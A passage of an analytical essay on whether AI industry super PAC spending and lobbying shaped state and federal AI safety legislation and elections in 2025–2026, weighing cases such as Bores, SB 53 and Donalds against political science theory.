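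The evidence is stronger in New York, where companies had asked Hochul to follow California's law before she did, so her wish to match California is a weak alternative to industry influence as an explanation. Election threats probably added little. Leading the Future named Bores as a target three weeks before Hochul's rewrite, but he and Gounardes still won back some of what she had removed.

Bores lost by a few thousand votes after $8 million of attacks, so the attacks may have decided the race. But groups funded by AI money spent more to help him than to hurt him, and Rogelberg noted that observers expected Lasher to win. If both sides' advertising worked equally well, Bores gained from AI money overall, though the attacks may have been more persuasive than the praise.

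The industry was most successful when a few people settled the wording in private, as in Hochul's negotiations, the last weeks of SB 53 and the drafting of the European Code, and least successful in public votes. The legislatures of California and New York passed the strict versions of their bills, and the US Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. One would expect this from Hall and Deardorff's theory, because a lobbyist's technical help is most useful to someone who has to write a clause. Connecticut is a partial exception, because its governor had the sole power to veto SB 5 but signed it.

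Existing policy is easier to defend than to change, which also explains part of the record. Companies that oppose a state's first frontier AI law are defending the status quo, but in Washington the industry needs Congress to pass a law that overrides state laws. Preemption failed in 2025 despite White House support. NDTV Profit noted that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill far more easily than its supporters can pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, likewise said after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

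The 60-vote requirement applies to preemption too. Rogelberg wrote that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future. Inaction does protect the network's donors from a strict federal law, but it also leaves the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force. The industry has at least put preemption on the agenda. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party lost the House four months later.

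### What 41 wins out of 48 can show

A network's success rate depends mostly on whom it chooses to support. Suppose a network backs 48 candidates, of whom 40 hold safe seats with a 97% chance of winning and eight are in even races. Even if it spent nothing, it should expect 42.8 of them to win. If very effective advertising raised the chance of winning each even race from 50% to 60%, the expected total would rise to only 43.6. Luck alone would typically move the result by nearly two seats in either direction, so nobody could detect the effect from the number of winners.

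The figures in this example are invented, but they resemble Leading the Future's record, and Public First's lower success rate is just as hard to interpret. A fairer test would compare each supported candidate's vote share with that of similar candidates in similar districts whom neither network supported. It would also need to account for the swing against Republicans in 2026.

Groups with a narrow interest may spend on elections without trying to change who wins. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) predicts that such groups will give mainly to candidates who are sure to win by a wide margin, while groups with general political aims will concentrate on close races. The paper's data on House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit the prediction, and so does Leading the Future's spending in 2026. Any benefit to the donors would come later, when the winners vote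 on AI bills.

In an early setback for the network, Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose after it had paid for advertisements supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. A super PAC cannot lawfully trade its spending for an official act or take back an advertisement that has already run, so it has no way to hold a politician to a policy position. Donalds also has his own reason to oppose preemption, which would take powers away from the office he is about to hold.

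Donalds is only one case, and a governor has no vote on federal preemption. He could still reward the network by vetoing a strict state bill or asking legislators to soften one. Votes by the members of Congress whom the network supported will be a better test after they take their seats in January 2027. But a vote for preemption by Jay Obernolte would be weak evidence of the network's influence, because he favoured it before the network helped him. Votes by Democrats with no earlier position on AI would be more informative.

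### Whether the threat of attack changed behaviour

Election spending could shape laws without changing the result of any election, if it made legislators afraid to write them. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a group can win support by threatening to help a politician's opponent, and if the politician gives way, the group never has to spend the money. Records of actual spending would then show only part of the group's influence. Kalla and Broockman compare studying only the money donors have spent with judging the role of guns in robberies by counting only the guns that robbers fire.

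Fairshake shows that politicians pay attention to unspent money. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported in May that the crypto network had $165 million and had not yet said which races it would enter. Republicans who had promoted the industry's bills were infuriated that the network was not yet helping them. That week the Senate Banking Committee advanced the Clarity Act, but the bill failed in the full Senate in September. The money attracted politicians who already supported the industry but did not win over enough others to pass the bill.

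No legislator appears to have said publicly that they dropped or softened an AI safety bill because they feared a super PAC. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a politician who gave way would have little reason to admit it, and a bill that nobody writes leaves no record. Kovacevich and White both believe that Leading the Future attacked Bores partly to warn others, but even if they are right, that doesn't show that the attack deterred anyone.

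Wiener's late changes to SB 53 are the most plausible example of the spending affecting a law. Meta announced its California super PAC while the legislature was still considering the bill, and Wiener, who later ran for Congress, had an electoral reason to avoid a fight. But lobbyists had been objecting to the bill well before the announcement, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Either would be enough to explain the changes, and nobody has documented a link to the super PAC.

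Several legislators have continued their efforts despite the pressure. Doug Fiefia, who plans to revive his Utah bill, told Axios in June, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." Newsom and Trahan proposed stricter measures in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and has a reason to make this claim, but the exit polls support it.

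Some targets may have gained from being attacked. Bores's allies say he did, but the two networks' polls conflict and do not show whether he did. Fiefia's case is clearer because he won, but the pressure on him came from the White House, not super PAC advertisements, and he may have beaten the incumbent for local reasons. Juliana Stratton is a better example because she won in Illinois despite attacks from a super PAC, Fairshake.

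An attack can also raise money for the other side. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future's role in defeating Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, and Public First's pledge to support its allies weakens threats that rely on their having no help. But Public First spent about $15 million on one Manhattan primary, and it could not do the same for every state legislator who introduces a bill. Kovacevich thought another battle like it was unlikely. The attacks may deter little-known legislators more than nationally known ones like Bores, who can raise money and attract reporters.

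The 2027 state sessions, the first since Bores's defeat, could help show whether fear of industry spending deters legislators. If it does, legislators facing competitive primaries should introduce fewer frontier AI bills than colleagues in safe seats with similar views. Counting bills would not be enough, because a nervous legislator could copy SB 53 instead of proposing a ban on dangerous releases, and could truthfully say that the governor would sign nothing stronger.
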